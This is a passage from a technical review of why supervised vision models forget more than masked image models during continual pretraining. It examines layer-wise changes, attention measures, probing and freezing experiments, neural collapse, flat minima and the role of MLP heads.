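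The sequence of ImageNet, Places and FireRisk would suit a comparison of the two methods, because all three datasets have labels. A supervised vision transformer of the same size as the masked model could train on them for the same number of epochs, with a new classification head at each stage. Reversing the sequence would show how much the result depends on ending with satellite images. To separate the effects of changing images and changing classes, both models could also train on DomainNet, with the supervised model keeping one classification head throughout. If the supervised model then forgot no more than the masked one, its greater forgetting in the earlier experiments probably came from the changing classes rather than from learning with labels itself.

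## Which layers change

Singh and colleagues' MAE lost 27 points of ImageNet accuracy after training on scenes and satellite images. Their probe used only the encoder's output, so it does not show which of the 12 layers caused the loss. If only the last few layers had changed, the earlier ones might still contain good features for ImageNet, whereas a change in the early layers would have altered the input to every later layer. In supervised networks, most of the change happens in the late layers. There is less evidence about masked models, and their layers have different roles from those in supervised networks even before continual pretraining.

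### The layers before any later training

Researchers often describe a transformer's layers by where their attention goes. Each layer of the Base vision transformer (ViT-B) has 12 attention heads, which work in parallel and mix the patches with different weights. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *An Experimental Study on Exploring Strong Lightweight Vision Transformers*, give formulas for two common measures of a head. For a single patch, they are

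attention distance = sum over all patches of (share of attention × distance to that patch)

attention entropy = −sum over all patches of (share of attention × log of that share)

The value for a head is the average over all patches in the image. A low distance means that attention is local, and a low entropy means that it is concentrated on a few patches. For example, if a patch divides its attention equally among its four direct neighbours, the attention distance is 1 patch and the entropy is log 4, or 1.39. If all its attention goes to a single patch ten positions away, the distance is 10 and the entropy is zero.

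In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling*, Xie, Geng and colleagues (2022) compared three ViT-B encoders, one trained with supervised learning, one with contrastive learning (MoCo v3) and one with SimMIM. In the supervised encoder, some early heads were local and concentrated, while attention in the late layers was global and broad. In its last three layers, the heads attended to nearly the same patches as each other. The contrastive encoder was much the same. The SimMIM encoder had both local and global heads in every layer, and its average attention distance fell slightly towards the output.

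Attention measures show where a layer gathers information, but not what that information is. Park, Kim and colleagues therefore fitted a linear probe to each layer's features in SimMIM and MoCo v3 (*What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, 2023). SimMIM's early layers gave higher accuracy than MoCo's. MoCo's accuracy kept rising with depth, while SimMIM's fell in the last layers. SimMIM's best layer scored lower than MoCo's best.

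Park and colleagues attribute the fall to SimMIM's linear head, which leaves the last encoder layers to act as a decoder, much as He and colleagues had argued. Their measurements of fine spatial detail in each layer's features support this explanation. SimMIM's last four layers reduced this detail. MAE's late encoder layers, apart from the very last, did not, and its separate decoder captured mainly coarser structure. Late layers therefore function differently in MAE and SimMIM, and findings about one may not hold for the other. BEiT's late layers may be more like SimMIM's, because BEiT also has a linear head.

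Training with MAE does not guarantee that the late layers will suit classification. Gao and colleagues trained a very small transformer (5.7 million weights) as an MAE with a one-layer decoder. Its late layers had low CKA with those of a supervised model of the same size. A standard Base-size MAE matched the supervised model better, although its final layer again matched less well. The two MAEs differed in both encoder size and decoder depth, so either could explain the difference.

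Neither Park and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues probed a supervised model layer by layer. Class information is still likely to concentrate in such a model's late layers, because the classification head receives only the last layer's features and training pushes these to separate the classes. At the extreme, the features of each class shrink towards a single point, which researchers call neural collapse.

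Xie and colleagues provide indirect evidence for this specialisation. They removed late layers from supervised and SimMIM versions of SwinV2-B, a larger relative of Swin-T, and fine-tuned the rest. After losing between two and eight layers, the supervised encoder became better at pose estimation (locating people's joints in an image) and estimated depth about as well as before. The SimMIM encoder did not benefit in this way. The supervised model's last layers therefore seem to have specialised in something of little use for either task.

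They also tested whether the layers were interchangeable. CKA between different layers was 0.9 to 1.0 in the SimMIM encoder and 0.5 to 1.0 in the supervised encoder. They then drew nine layers at random from the 18 in the longest part of SwinV2-B, loaded their weights into the first nine positions and fine-tuned the model.

| | Supervised | SimMIM |
|---|---|---|
| Pose estimation, original layers (higher is better) | 75.8 | 75.5 |
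| Pose estimation, random layers | 74.9 | 75.2 |
| Depth error, original layers (lower is better) | 0.376 | 0.382 |
| Depth error, random layers | 0.443 | 0.434 |

The supervised model's performance dropped slightly more on both tasks. Its depth error rose by 0.067, compared with 0.052 for SimMIM, but there is no measure of spread. Fine-tuning could also have repaired some of the damage in both models. SimMIM's layers are probably more alike than a supervised model's, but much less interchangeable than a CKA above 0.9 might suggest.

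### Why fine-tuning may miss changes in late layers

Two other experiments reset some of a pretrained encoder's layers to random weights before fine-tuning. Park and colleagues found that resetting the early layers hurt SimMIM more than MoCo, while resetting the late layers did SimMIM little harm. They ran each test only once. Gao and colleagues kept the first few layers of their small MAE and reset the rest. On ImageNet, with over a million labelled images, these few layers provided most of the benefit of pretraining. On smaller datasets the late layers also mattered, and more so as the number of images fell.

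A masked model's late layers could change a good deal without much effect on fine-tuning accuracy, provided there are enough labels. Cossu and colleagues' BEiT lost only 3.7 points after full fine-tuning, but its late layers may have changed more than this drop suggests. A test with few labels would be more likely to detect such changes.

Fine-tuning also changes the layers it is used to test. Xie and colleagues trained a SimMIM encoder further on ImageNet labels and found that its attention came to resemble a supervised model's, although the heads in its last two layers remained more varied. Researchers therefore have to examine the effect of later pretraining on each layer before they fine-tune the encoder.

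The late layers of a masked model may also hold more information specific to its training images. In *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024) measured how much more consistently each layer represented altered versions of an image in encoders that had trained on it than in encoders that had not. On a scale from 0 (no memorisation) to 1, the score for a small MAE trained on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.039 in the second layer to 0.303 in the twelfth. Memorisation accumulates from layer to layer, and the twelfth layer itself added only 0.032. Later training might erase these traces of individual images first, but Wang and colleagues did not test that.

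### Resetting and freezing layers in supervised networks

The best evidence on where supervised networks forget comes from Ramasesh and colleagues, because they altered layers and measured the effect on accuracy. They trained three types of convolutional network on five classes of CIFAR-10 and then on the other five, with a separate head for each task. The CKA similarity between features before and after the second task was high in the early layers and lower in the late ones. They then ran two tests of how this change affected accuracy.

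1. **Freezing.** They kept a block of layers fixed during the second task, starting with the layer nearest the image. Fixing the first few layers hardly reduced accuracy on the second task, so the network did not need to change them.
2. **Resetting.** After the second task, they returned a block of layers to the weights it had after the first task, and tested the network on the first task again. Resetting the late layers recovered much of the lost accuracy. Resetting the early layers helped far less.

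The resetting test shows that changes in the late layers caused most of the fall in accuracy. It also shows that changes in the early layers mattered little, because the old late layers still worked with the new early ones.

However, the test used the old head, so it located the change that stopped the old classifier from working, which need not be a loss of information. In the same study, a new linear classifier on the ResNet's internal activations recovered almost all the accuracy on the first task, so much of the change in the late layers must have rearranged the information without destroying it. Finding where the features themselves lose information would require resetting each block and then training a new probe.

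Ramasesh and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the labels stayed the same. CIFAR-100 sorts its 100 classes into broader groups, such as aquatic mammals. The network had to name the group in both tasks, but the images came from different classes within it, such as dolphins in the first task and seals in the second. The late layers again changed more than the early ones, and freezing the early layers again made little difference to performance on the second task.

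Late layers evidently change even without new classes. This matters for the comparison with masked image modelling because new classes at each stage are one possible reason why supervised models forget more. Late layers may change less without new classes, but the two experiments used different images and tasks, so comparing them cannot show how much less.

### CKA after training on iNaturalist

Cossu and colleagues used CKA to compare their models before and after the five stages of iNaturalist. The early layers of ResNet101, ViT and BEiT all stayed similar. The late layers of the two supervised models changed a lot, while BEiT's changed much less. The paper presents these results as heatmaps without exact figures.

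ResNet101 and ViT have very different architectures, so their shared pattern is more likely due to the training objective than to the architecture. The result also fits the linear probe scores, which fell sharply for both supervised models but not for BEiT. Cossu and colleagues conclude that heavy changes in the late layers are enough to cause forgetting, but their experiment cannot establish this because they did not reset or freeze any layers. Ramasesh and colleagues' resetting test makes it plausible for ResNet101, but nobody in these studies tested a supervised transformer or BEiT this way.

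It is also unclear which models the heatmaps compare. The text describes the pretrained encoders, but the caption uses the symbols that Cossu and colleagues use elsewhere for fine-tuned models. If the models had already been fine-tuned on the same task, the fine-tuning could have made their late layers more alike and hidden some of the change.

BEiT's high CKA might be weak evidence that its features changed little, even if the comparison used the pretrained encoders. SimMIM's layers have a CKA of at least 0.9 with each other, yet Park and colleagues found that probe accuracy rises and then falls across them. Two sets of features can therefore have a very high CKA and still differ in how well they separate classes. If BEiT's layers are as alike as SimMIM's, CKA could easily miss changes that affect classification.

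### What CKA can miss

Stretching one feature can sharply lower CKA, so a low CKA does not mean that an encoder has lost information. Ramasesh and colleagues also mention a training method that prevents forgetting however much the late layers change. It keeps the weight changes for the new task from interfering with the old task, so the outputs for the old task stay the same even though the features change.

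Features can also move to another layer. Merlin, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers*, looked for this by studying invariances, meaning changes to an image that leave a layer's features almost the same. Their method works as follows:

1. Take an image and a layer of the original encoder.
2. Generate a second image that produces nearly the same features in that layer, even if it looks different.
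3. Pass both images through a layer of the further-trained encoder.
4. Use CKA over many such pairs to measure whether this layer also treats the two images alike.

In one experiment, a 12-layer vision transformer was first trained on ImageNet labels. One copy was then trained to classify CIFAR-10 images and another to reconstruct them from unmasked inputs. In the classification copy, CKA between the early layers before and after this training was almost 1, yet those layers had lost some of their old invariances and gained new ones. High CKA therefore does not show that a layer still responds to images in the same way.

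Some invariances also seemed to move between layers. In the classification copy, the invariances of the original layers 6 to 12 matched layers 4 to 8 better than their old positions. In the reconstruction copy, some late invariances moved towards the input, and those of the first two layers moved deeper. The shifts were small, and comparing with the best-matching layer instead of the same layer raised the score by at most 0.07, where 1 is a perfect match. Still, comparing each layer only with its own earlier version could overstate the loss.

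Merlin and colleagues call the loss of an old invariance "forgetting", but this differs from losing information, because the layer can now distinguish images that it used to represent alike. Gaining an invariance is closer to losing information, because the layer now ignores a difference that it used to represent. Neither change necessarily affects accuracy on the old data, since the difference may be unrelated to the class.

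Their comparison also suggests that a reconstruction loss does not by itself keep layers stable. CKA fell further in every layer of the copy trained on reconstruction than in the copy trained on classification. One likely reason is that the model had switched objectives, whereas BEiT in Cossu and colleagues' experiment kept its original objective. To separate the effect of the loss from the effect of switching, one could also train a masked model further on labels and compare how much its layers change.

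Linear probes at every layer would measure the loss of class information more directly. None of these studies fitted such probes on a masked model's earlier data both before and after later training. Singh and colleagues' MAE would be a good model to test because its output features lost so much. If a probe on its eighth layer did as well on ImageNet after training on the satellite images as before, most of the damage would be in the last four layers. Probing several layers is even more important for SimMIM, because its output may not have been its best layer for classification even before the later training.

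### Attention during training on groups of classes

Yoon and colleagues measured attention distance and entropy on images from a held-out tenth group of ImageNet classes while their models trained on the other nine. They compared a standard vision transformer (ViT) after the first group with the same model after the ninth, and tracked changes in Swin-T after every group.

| | Early layers of ViT | Late layers of ViT | Swin-T |
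|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised and SimSiam | Attention became more local | Attention became more global and was broad in most heads | Distance fell, with the largest changes in early layers; entropy stayed fairly high |
| SimMIM | Local and global heads, with more variety over time | Local and global heads, with more variety over time | Distance fell faster than in the supervised model; entropy was lower and heads more varied |

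Attention distance needs to be read separately for ViT and Swin-T, because Swin-T's windows prevent a patch from attending to the whole image as it can in ViT. The windows also shift from one layer to the next, so the distance alternates between higher and lower values. A late Swin-T layer with a short attention distance may therefore be as global as its design allows. Yoon and colleagues describe the two architectures as behaving similarly, but their clearest evidence that supervised late layers become more global comes from ViT alone.

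The large changes in the early layers of the supervised Swin-T seem to contradict Ramasesh and colleagues, who found that early layers stay stable. The results probably differ because Yoon and colleagues' models began with random weights and had seen only 12,800 images by the end of the first stage, so their early layers were still learning basic features. The networks in Cossu and colleagues' experiment had completed a full pretraining run.

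Yoon and colleagues interpret local attention as a sign of general features, such as edges and textures, and global attention as a sign of class-specific features. On this reading, SimMIM learns general features throughout the encoder, while supervised training makes the late layers more specialised. The accuracy results are compatible with this, since SimMIM gained more after fine-tuning and the supervised model did better on the linear probe. But Yoon and colleagues are inconsistent about which kind of attention is general, because they attribute the generality of masked models to global attention when they discuss the probe results.

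These attention changes are also not directly linked to forgetting. SimMIM's attention distance changed faster than the supervised model's, yet SimMIM's accuracy on the first group rose on both tests, so a large change in attention can evidently accompany better features.

### Freezing layers in supervised and masked models

Yoon and colleagues also ran the only experiment in these studies that froze layers in both a supervised and a masked model during sequential training. After training on the first group of classes, they froze either the two earliest or the two latest layers and trained the remaining layers on the next eight groups, then fine-tuned the model on the held-out tenth group. Freezing either pair of layers clearly reduced the supervised model's improvement, and reduced that of the masked model, an MAE, by less. The results appear only in a chart, without exact figures.

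One explanation is that the masked model's other layers can compensate for the frozen ones. In an appendix, Yoon and colleagues report that freezing some layers made attention in the masked model's trainable layers change more, becoming more local and concentrated. They saw no significant change like this in the supervised model. This fits Xie and colleagues' finding that SimMIM's layers are more alike, although the evidence does not all come from the same method. Yoon and colleagues call their masked model SimMIM in the appendix but MAE in the main text.

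A less interesting explanation is also possible: the two models may have had different encoders. Yoon and colleagues give ViT-B as the encoder for MAE but do not name the supervised model's encoder. If it was Swin-T, the comparison would be unfair because Swin-T's layers get wider towards the output. Its last two layers contain about half of the network's weights, compared with a sixth in ViT-B, so freezing them would leave the supervised model with much less capacity to learn. This would not explain the effect of freezing the first two layers, which contain only about 1% of Swin-T's weights.

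The MAE may also have had less improvement to lose. Its scores were low compared with SimMIM's, which suggests that it learned slowly in such short stages. Fine-tuning then updated every layer, including the previously frozen ones, which could have repaired some of the harm.

Above all, the experiment measures how well a model keeps learning, not how much it forgets. The held-out group was new to both models, so a lower score means that freezing kept them from learning useful features. To test forgetting, Yoon and colleagues could have fitted a linear probe to the same models on the first group. The supervised model lost 6 points on that test without freezing. If freezing its last two layers had prevented the loss and freezing the first two had not, that would have been good evidence that a supervised transformer forgets mainly in its late layers. The same test on the MAE would have shown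 whether masked models follow that pattern.

The early layers of Ramasesh and colleagues' supervised networks did not need to change, but those of Yoon and colleagues' supervised model did. The studies used different architectures and tests, but Yoon and colleagues' short first stage of training probably also contributed to the difference, because the layers they froze were still far from fully trained. Their result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of freezing the early layers of a fully pretrained model.

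## Why the two objectives forget differently: explanations and tests

Supervised models forgot more than masked ones in most of the direct comparisons, and their late layers changed more. Researchers have proposed four reasons. Training with labels may reward a network for discarding features that do not separate the current classes. Masked prediction may keep old features useful because the task is the same at every stage. Self-supervised training may lead to weights that can change more before accuracy drops. Finally, the labels may matter little, and supervised models may forget more because they usually have a very simple head.

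More than one of these explanations could be true. But most of the experiments that test them use contrastive models or related methods, and Masip and colleagues warn that few studies have checked whether findings carry over from one family of self-supervised methods to another.

### Labels and neural collapse

Supervised training does not penalize a network for discarding differences between images with the same label. At the extreme, this leads to neural collapse, in which the feature vectors of each class converge to a single point and the class points are spread out symmetrically. With 100 classes, those points can differ from one another in at most 99 directions, even if each feature vector has 768 numbers.

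Suppose a network first learns to name bird species and then learns to sort photographs into beaches, forests and towns. Birds appear in both sets of images, but in the second stage a gull and a tern on the same beach have the same label. Species now varies within a class, so training tends to remove information about it from the network's features.

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) looked for this compression layer by layer in *The Tunnel Effect*. They trained several kinds of network to classify small images and fitted a linear probe to each layer. In a 19-layer VGG, a plain convolutional network, the probe at the seventh layer reached 95% of the final accuracy on CIFAR-10. They call the layers up to such a point the extractor and the rest the tunnel. To measure compression, they counted the directions in which a layer's features varied at least a thousandth as much as in the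 strongest direction. This count fell through the tunnel to about ten, the number of classes, and probe accuracy on ten unfamiliar classes from CIFAR-100 fell along with it. Training on fewer classes made the tunnel longer.

They then trained a VGG on two tasks of five CIFAR-10 classes each, saved both halves of the network after each task, and recombined them. The table shows percentage accuracy with each task's own classifier.

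| Extractor saved after | Tunnel saved after | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | Task 1 | 92.0 | 56.8 |
| Task 1 | Task 2 | 92.5 | 58.0 |
| Task 2 | Task 2 | 50.8 | 93.9 |
| Task 2 | Task 1 | 50.7 | 93.7 |

Swapping the tunnels made almost no difference, so the drop from 92% to 51% came from changes in the extractor. The tunnel also lowered accuracy by making information that the changed extractor had kept harder to recover. A new classifier for the first task reached only 56.1% on top of the tunnel, but 74.4% directly on the extractor. When the second task had fewer classes than the first, the tunnel trained on it also performed poorly on the first task, which is expected if a tunnel keeps only about as many directions as its task has classes. Shorter networks, with less of a tunnel, learned the tasks about as well as longer ones and forgot much less.

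Much of this may not apply to large pretrained models. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 64 supervised networks and measured how far probe accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell between the best layer and the one before the classifier. It fell by more than a fifth in 39 networks and by 5% or less in four. More classes, higher resolution and randomly cropped and flipped images all weakened the tunnel effect. Cropping and flipping alone raised the average share of accuracy retained from 64% to 78%.

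Harun and colleagues also probed eight widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet, three with labels and five without. Only the ResNet-50s had a tunnel, which was weak and appeared both with and without labels. The supervised vision transformer had none. The smaller transformer that Cossu and colleagues trained further on iNaturalist was the same size, so it probably had no tunnel at the start, yet it lost 44 points on the linear probe. Compression could explain that loss only if the compression developed during the later stages.

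Swapping layers also gave a different result on larger images. Harun and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on two tasks of 50 ImageNet classes. When they replaced the first task's tunnel with the second's, accuracy on the first task fell from 74.4% to 54.3%, so these late layers had learned something specific to each task. This agrees with Ramasesh and colleagues, who recovered much of the lost accuracy by resetting late layers. But the two swapping experiments used different architectures as well as different images, and either difference could explain why their results disagree.

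Some evidence suggests that supervised features lose detail as training continues. Hu and colleagues took four images from the first stage of their distant class sequence and tried to reconstruct them from the features of each later model. They could still recover the main content from the contrastive model's features after the last stage, but the supervised model's features lost more detail with every stage. This is what the explanation predicts, though four images are a small sample. A masked autoencoder might do at least as well as the contrastive model, since its training rewards pixel detail, but neither this experiment nor the layer exchanges included one.

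### The same task at every stage

An MAE's task stays the same between stages, so a feature it has learned for fur still lowers its loss wherever fur appears in the new images. In a supervised model, the same feature may no longer lower the loss, even on images with fur, if the new labels don't depend on it.

A small linear example makes this more precise, though it does not model any of the experiments. The example has one old feature, with mean zero and variance *v* in the new images. The encoder multiplies this feature by a weight *w*, which starts at 1. Training minimises half the mean squared error plus (*d*/2)*w*², where the second term is weight decay, a common penalty of strength *d* that pulls weights towards zero.

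If the new labels are unrelated to the feature, passing it on adds an error of ½*vw*². Training then shrinks the weight:

rate of change of *w* = −(*v* + *d*)*w*, so *w*(*t*) = exp(−(*v* + *d*)*t*)

where *t* is the amount of training. Now suppose that the task is masked prediction and that a hidden patch repeats the feature exactly. The error is ½*v*(1 − *w*)², which is zero if the encoder passes the feature on in full:

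rate of change of *w* = *v*(1 − *w*) − *dw*, so *w* settles at *v*/(*v* + *d*)

If the feature never occurs in the new images, *v* is zero and both error terms disappear. Only weight decay then changes the weight, so *w*(*t*) = exp(−*dt*) under either objective. With *d* = 0.1 and *t* = 5, the weights are as follows.

| Variance of the old feature in the new images | Weight with unrelated labels | Weight with masked prediction |
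|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The example predicts a large gap in forgetting between the two objectives when the new images still contain the old features, and a small gap when they don't. The large gap on iNaturalist fits this prediction, because its photographs share many features with ImageNet. The MAE's heavy loss of ImageNet accuracy after training on satellite images also fits, but there is no supervised model on that sequence to compare it with, so the size of the gap is unknown.

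In general, *w* settles at *c*/(*v* + *d*), where *c* is the covariance between the feature and the network's target, and *c* is zero when the labels ignore the feature completely. New labels that depend on an old feature will therefore preserve it too. The difference in forgetting between the two objectives should be modest if the new classes need the old features, and largest if the new images still contain those features but the labels ignore them.

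This may be why the gap grew in Hu and colleagues' experiments when the classes became less alike. The supervised model's backward transfer was 15 points worse than the contrastive model's on the random class sequence and 27 points worse on the distant one. Both sequences consist of ordinary photographs, so images in the distant groups would still have contained many of the old features, but the new labels probably depended on fewer of them.

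In the masked case, the final weight does not depend on the starting weight, so an encoder that began with *w* = 0 would also end at *v*/(*v* + *d*). If the new images contain the old feature, a masked model that retained it and one that has only just learned it end with the same weight. A stable score on old data is therefore weak evidence of retention, as Hess and colleagues concluded from their experiments with Barlow Twins.

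The example simplifies forgetting in two ways. First, a small weight does not erase a feature, and a linear probe could in principle scale it back up. The feature becomes hard to use only when other features are much larger. Second, real networks store many features in the same weights, so learning a new feature can overwrite an old one that never appears in the new images. This interference could make networks trained with either objective forget much more than the bottom row of the table suggests.

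### What masked prediction fails to preserve

If no hidden patch depends on the feature, *c* is zero, and masked prediction shrinks the weight just as unrelated labels do, even though the task hasn't changed. *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models* (Maye-Lasserre, Nguyen and Simidjievski, 2026) reports something similar with recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG).

They trained one encoder to reconstruct hidden parts of the recordings and another to do this and predict labels. Partway through training, they copied the second encoder. One copy kept both objectives, and the other continued with reconstruction alone. Both saw the same recordings in the same order, with the same parts hidden. At each test, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its features.

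The table gives results for identifying which movement a person is imagining and for detecting the brain's brief responses to particular events. The scores are Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| | Imagined movement | Brief responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only, at the time of copying | 0.074 | 0.005 |
| Reconstruction and labels, at the time of copying | 0.367 | 0.277 |
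| Both objectives kept to the end | 0.291 | 0.260 |
| Labels dropped after copying | 0.146 | 0.013 |

The encoder lost most of the features it had learned from labels once it trained on reconstruction alone, even though the recordings stayed the same. Its reconstruction loss remained within 1% of the loss of an encoder never trained with labels, so good reconstruction evidently did not require those features.

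This weakens the claim that reconstruction preserves whatever features an encoder has already learned. It matters less for a masked model that has never trained on labels, because that model learned all its features through reconstruction. Recordings of brain activity may also differ from photographs in how closely their labels relate to what is easy to reconstruct. For sleep stages and abnormal recordings, Maye-Lasserre and colleagues found that reconstruction alone produced useful features and that labels added much less.

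Reconstruction may also favour the wrong features in images. Balestriero and LeCun, whom Maye-Lasserre and colleagues cite, argue that it favours components with high variance, which can be irrelevant to recognising objects. In the linear example with *d* = 0.1, a feature with a variance of 1 likewise keeps a weight of 0.91, but one with a variance of 0.01 ends at 0.09. A model may therefore keep the colour of the lawn behind a dog but lose a detail that distinguishes its breed from another, because that detail affects only a few pixels.

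How much an encoder has to represent also depends on how easy the hidden parts are to guess. Xie and Alanwar (2026) show in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable* that the loss in masked prediction reaches its minimum when the features contain whatever helps to predict the target. If blending nearby colours is enough, the encoder does not need to represent the object. They trained small vision transformers on 100 ImageNet classes, hiding the same number of patches in different arrangements. With pixels as the target, linear probe accuracy was 52.9% when the hidden patches formed thin strips, which are easy to fill in from either side, and 59.8% when they formed four blocks.

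They didn't train any of their models on a sequence of datasets, but the result matters for models trained that way. If an encoder moves to a dataset of smoother images, it could fill more of each masked gap by blending colours. Training would then stop rewarding some of its old features, even though the loss function is the same.

The shape of the hidden area mattered much more for I-JEPA, whose probe accuracy ranged from 40.3% to 65.3%. Its targets are features from a slowly updated copy of its encoder, so they change as the encoder does. The idea of an unchanging task therefore fits MAE, SimMIM and BEiT with fixed codes better than it fits I-JEPA.

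### Flat minima

Training ends near a minimum of the loss, where small changes to the weights no longer reduce it. As the weights move away from the minimum, the loss rises slowly if the minimum is flat and quickly if it is sharp. Hu and colleagues suggest that self-supervised models forget less because they reach flatter minima, so weight changes in later stages do less damage.

A supervised loss and a contrastive loss are on different scales, so they compared accuracies instead. Let *a* be the model's nearest-neighbour accuracy and *a*′ its accuracy after a change to its weights. Their measure, slightly rewritten, is

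sharpness = the largest value of (*a* − *a*′)/*a*, over all weight changes of size at most ε‖θ‖

where ‖θ‖ is the length of the vector of all the weights and ε sets how large the changes may be. A sharpness of 0.47 means that the worst change found removed 47% of the accuracy. If a model started at 60%, that would leave it at about 32%. With a sharpness of 0.14, it would still score about 52%.

Hu and colleagues measured this after the first stage of three ImageNet sequences, for supervised ResNet-50s and ones trained with the contrastive method MoCo-v2.

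| | Supervised, ε = 0.1 | Contrastive, ε = 0.1 | Supervised, ε = 0.3 | Contrastive, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance (almost no shift) | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Random class | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Distant class | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.71 |

The contrastive model was flatter in every comparison. But the sharpness figures cannot show whether a flatter model forgets proportionally less, because Hu and colleagues warn against comparing them between sequences. The first stage has 1,000 classes in the instance sequence and about 250 in the others, so the difficulty of the nearest-neighbour test varies. The figures therefore allow only a comparison of two kinds of model, which differ in much besides flatness and forgetting.

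The researchers also searched for the worst change by trying only 50 random ones. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so they almost certainly missed far more damaging changes. Later training follows the gradients of the new data rather than a random direction, and a minimum that is flat in most directions can still be steep in the direction training takes.

A second test took into account the direction in which training moved the weights. Hu and colleagues moved the weights in a straight line from the model after stage one to the model after stage two and tracked performance along that line. The contrastive model's performance changed more slowly. However, the line ends at the model after stage two, so a smaller total change along it partly restates that the contrastive model forgot less.

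Forgetting depends on how far the weights move as well as how flat the minimum is. Near a minimum, moving the weights by a distance *r* raises the old loss by about ½*hr*², where *h* is the curvature in that direction. If one model had a quarter of another's curvature but its weights moved twice as far, its old loss would rise by the same amount. To test the hypothesis, researchers would need to measure *h* and *r* along the path that training takes.

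In the linear example, the two objectives forget very differently even though their minima are equally flat. The loss has curvature *v* + *d* under both, but the minima are in different places, so the weight ends up at zero under one objective and at *v*/(*v* + *d*) under the other. Flatter minima may still help in real networks, but the objectives can forget differently without them.

Masip and colleagues nevertheless present a smoother and flatter loss as one of two core reasons why self-supervised models resist forgetting, citing three studies. Hu and colleagues report sharpness only for MoCo-v2. They also trained BYOL, a related method, but tested only how well its features transferred to other datasets. There seem to be no published sharpness measurements for a masked image model trained in stages.

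### A small head on a supervised model

Contrastive methods usually place a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of fully connected layers, between the encoder and the loss, and discard it after training. Supervised models usually have a single linear layer there, so comparisons between the two often change this head along with the objective. Hu and colleagues' experiments change both, since MoCo-v2 has an MLP head.

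In *Revisiting Supervision for Continual Representation Learning*, Marczak, Cygert and colleagues (2023) gave supervised models an MLP head as well. They trained ResNet-18 encoders on successive groups of classes without replay, discarded the heads, and measured nearest-neighbour accuracy over all the classes. Their self-supervised methods were Barlow Twins and the contrastive method SimCLR. Accuracies are in per cent.

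| | CIFAR-10, 5 stages | CIFAR-100, 5 stages | CIFAR-100, 20 stages | 100 ImageNet classes, 5 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, linear head | 59.8 | 45.3 | 23.1 | 40.4 |
| Supervised, MLP head | 65.9 | 61.9 | 47.1 | 62.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 76.2 | 54.1 | 40.0 | 57.0 |
| SimCLR | 72.4 | 48.9 | 33.4 | 54.7 |

With a linear head, the supervised model came last on all four sequences, but with an MLP head it came first on all of them except CIFAR-10. Each CIFAR-10 stage has only two classes, which puts very little pressure on a supervised model to learn varied features, so this result fits the first explanation. On CIFAR-100 in five stages, the supervised model with an MLP head still beat both self-supervised methods when 40% of its labels were wrong.

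The MLP head raised accuracy and also reduced forgetting. When models trained on CIFAR-10 were then trained on CIFAR-100, their accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 12.4 points with the linear head, 9.7 with Barlow Twins and 4.5 with the MLP head. When the second dataset was SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the drops were 64.1, 33.8 and 30.6 points, respectively.

Marczak and colleagues also compared these models with ones that had never trained on CIFAR-10. Training on CIFAR-10 first raised the MLP model's CIFAR-10 accuracy by 4.3 points after CIFAR-100 and 6.4 after SVHN. It raised the linear-head model's accuracy by about 2 points in both cases, but lowered that of Barlow Twins by 1.8 and 3.7 points. By this test, the MLP model retained the most and Barlow Twins retained nothing. After CIFAR-100, Barlow Twins had a smaller drop than the linear-head model mostly because it started lower,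 at 88.8% on CIFAR-10 against 93.7%. After SVHN, its drop was smaller mainly because it had learned more useful features from SVHN itself. A Barlow Twins model trained on SVHN alone scored 58.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 27.3% for a linear-head model.

The MLP head seems to work by preventing neural collapse in the encoder. With a linear head, most of the variation in the encoder's features lay in about as many directions as there were classes. With an MLP head, it spread over many more directions, much as in the self-supervised models, and the number of directions grew from stage to stage. The evidence for the head's role does not contradict the first explanation, because training on labels may still favour discarding information, but with an MLP head this can happen in the head instead of the encoder.

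### How a head could absorb the shrinking

The linear example can show how this might work. Add a head that multiplies the feature by its own weight *b*, so that the output is *b* × *w* × the feature. The new labels still push the output towards zero, but training can now get there by shrinking either weight. Without weight decay, the rates are

rate of change of *w* = −*vb*²*w*, and rate of change of *b* = −*vw*²*b*

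Each weight shrinks at a rate that depends on the size of the other, and the difference *w*² − *b*² stays constant. Suppose *v* = 1 and *w* starts at 1. If *b* is fixed at 1, *w* falls to 0.007 by *t* = 5. If *b* also starts at 1 but can change, both weights fall to 0.30 in that time. If *b* starts at 0.1, as it might in a new head with small random weights, *b* shrinks towards zero but the encoder's weight *w* never drops below 0.99, so the encoder keeps the feature.

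A standard linear classifier is already a head of this kind, so the original example, which has no trainable head, exaggerates how quickly supervised training removes a feature. An extra linear layer helped little when Marczak and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 in five stages, raising accuracy only from 45.3% to 46.7%. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each feature to a fixed variance, raised it to 57.3%. The full MLP, with another linear layer and a simple non-linear function, reached 61.5%.

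Batch normalisation would protect the encoder especially well in the linear example. If the head rescales the feature to a variance of 1, the output no longer depends on the size of *w*, so the labels have no effect on *w* and shrink only the head's own weight. This could be why normalisation helped most, but Marczak and colleagues did not test this mechanism, and batch normalisation affects training in other ways.

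### Retraining the classifier

Lee, Zhong and Wang (2022), in *Do Pre-trained Models Benefit Equally in Continual Learning?*, also trace forgetting to the head, but for a different reason. In supervised training, the features and the classifier are usually trained together, but with SimCLR, they fitted the classifier separately at the end of each stage. They suspected that this separation, rather than the absence of labels, accounted for much of SimCLR's lower forgetting.

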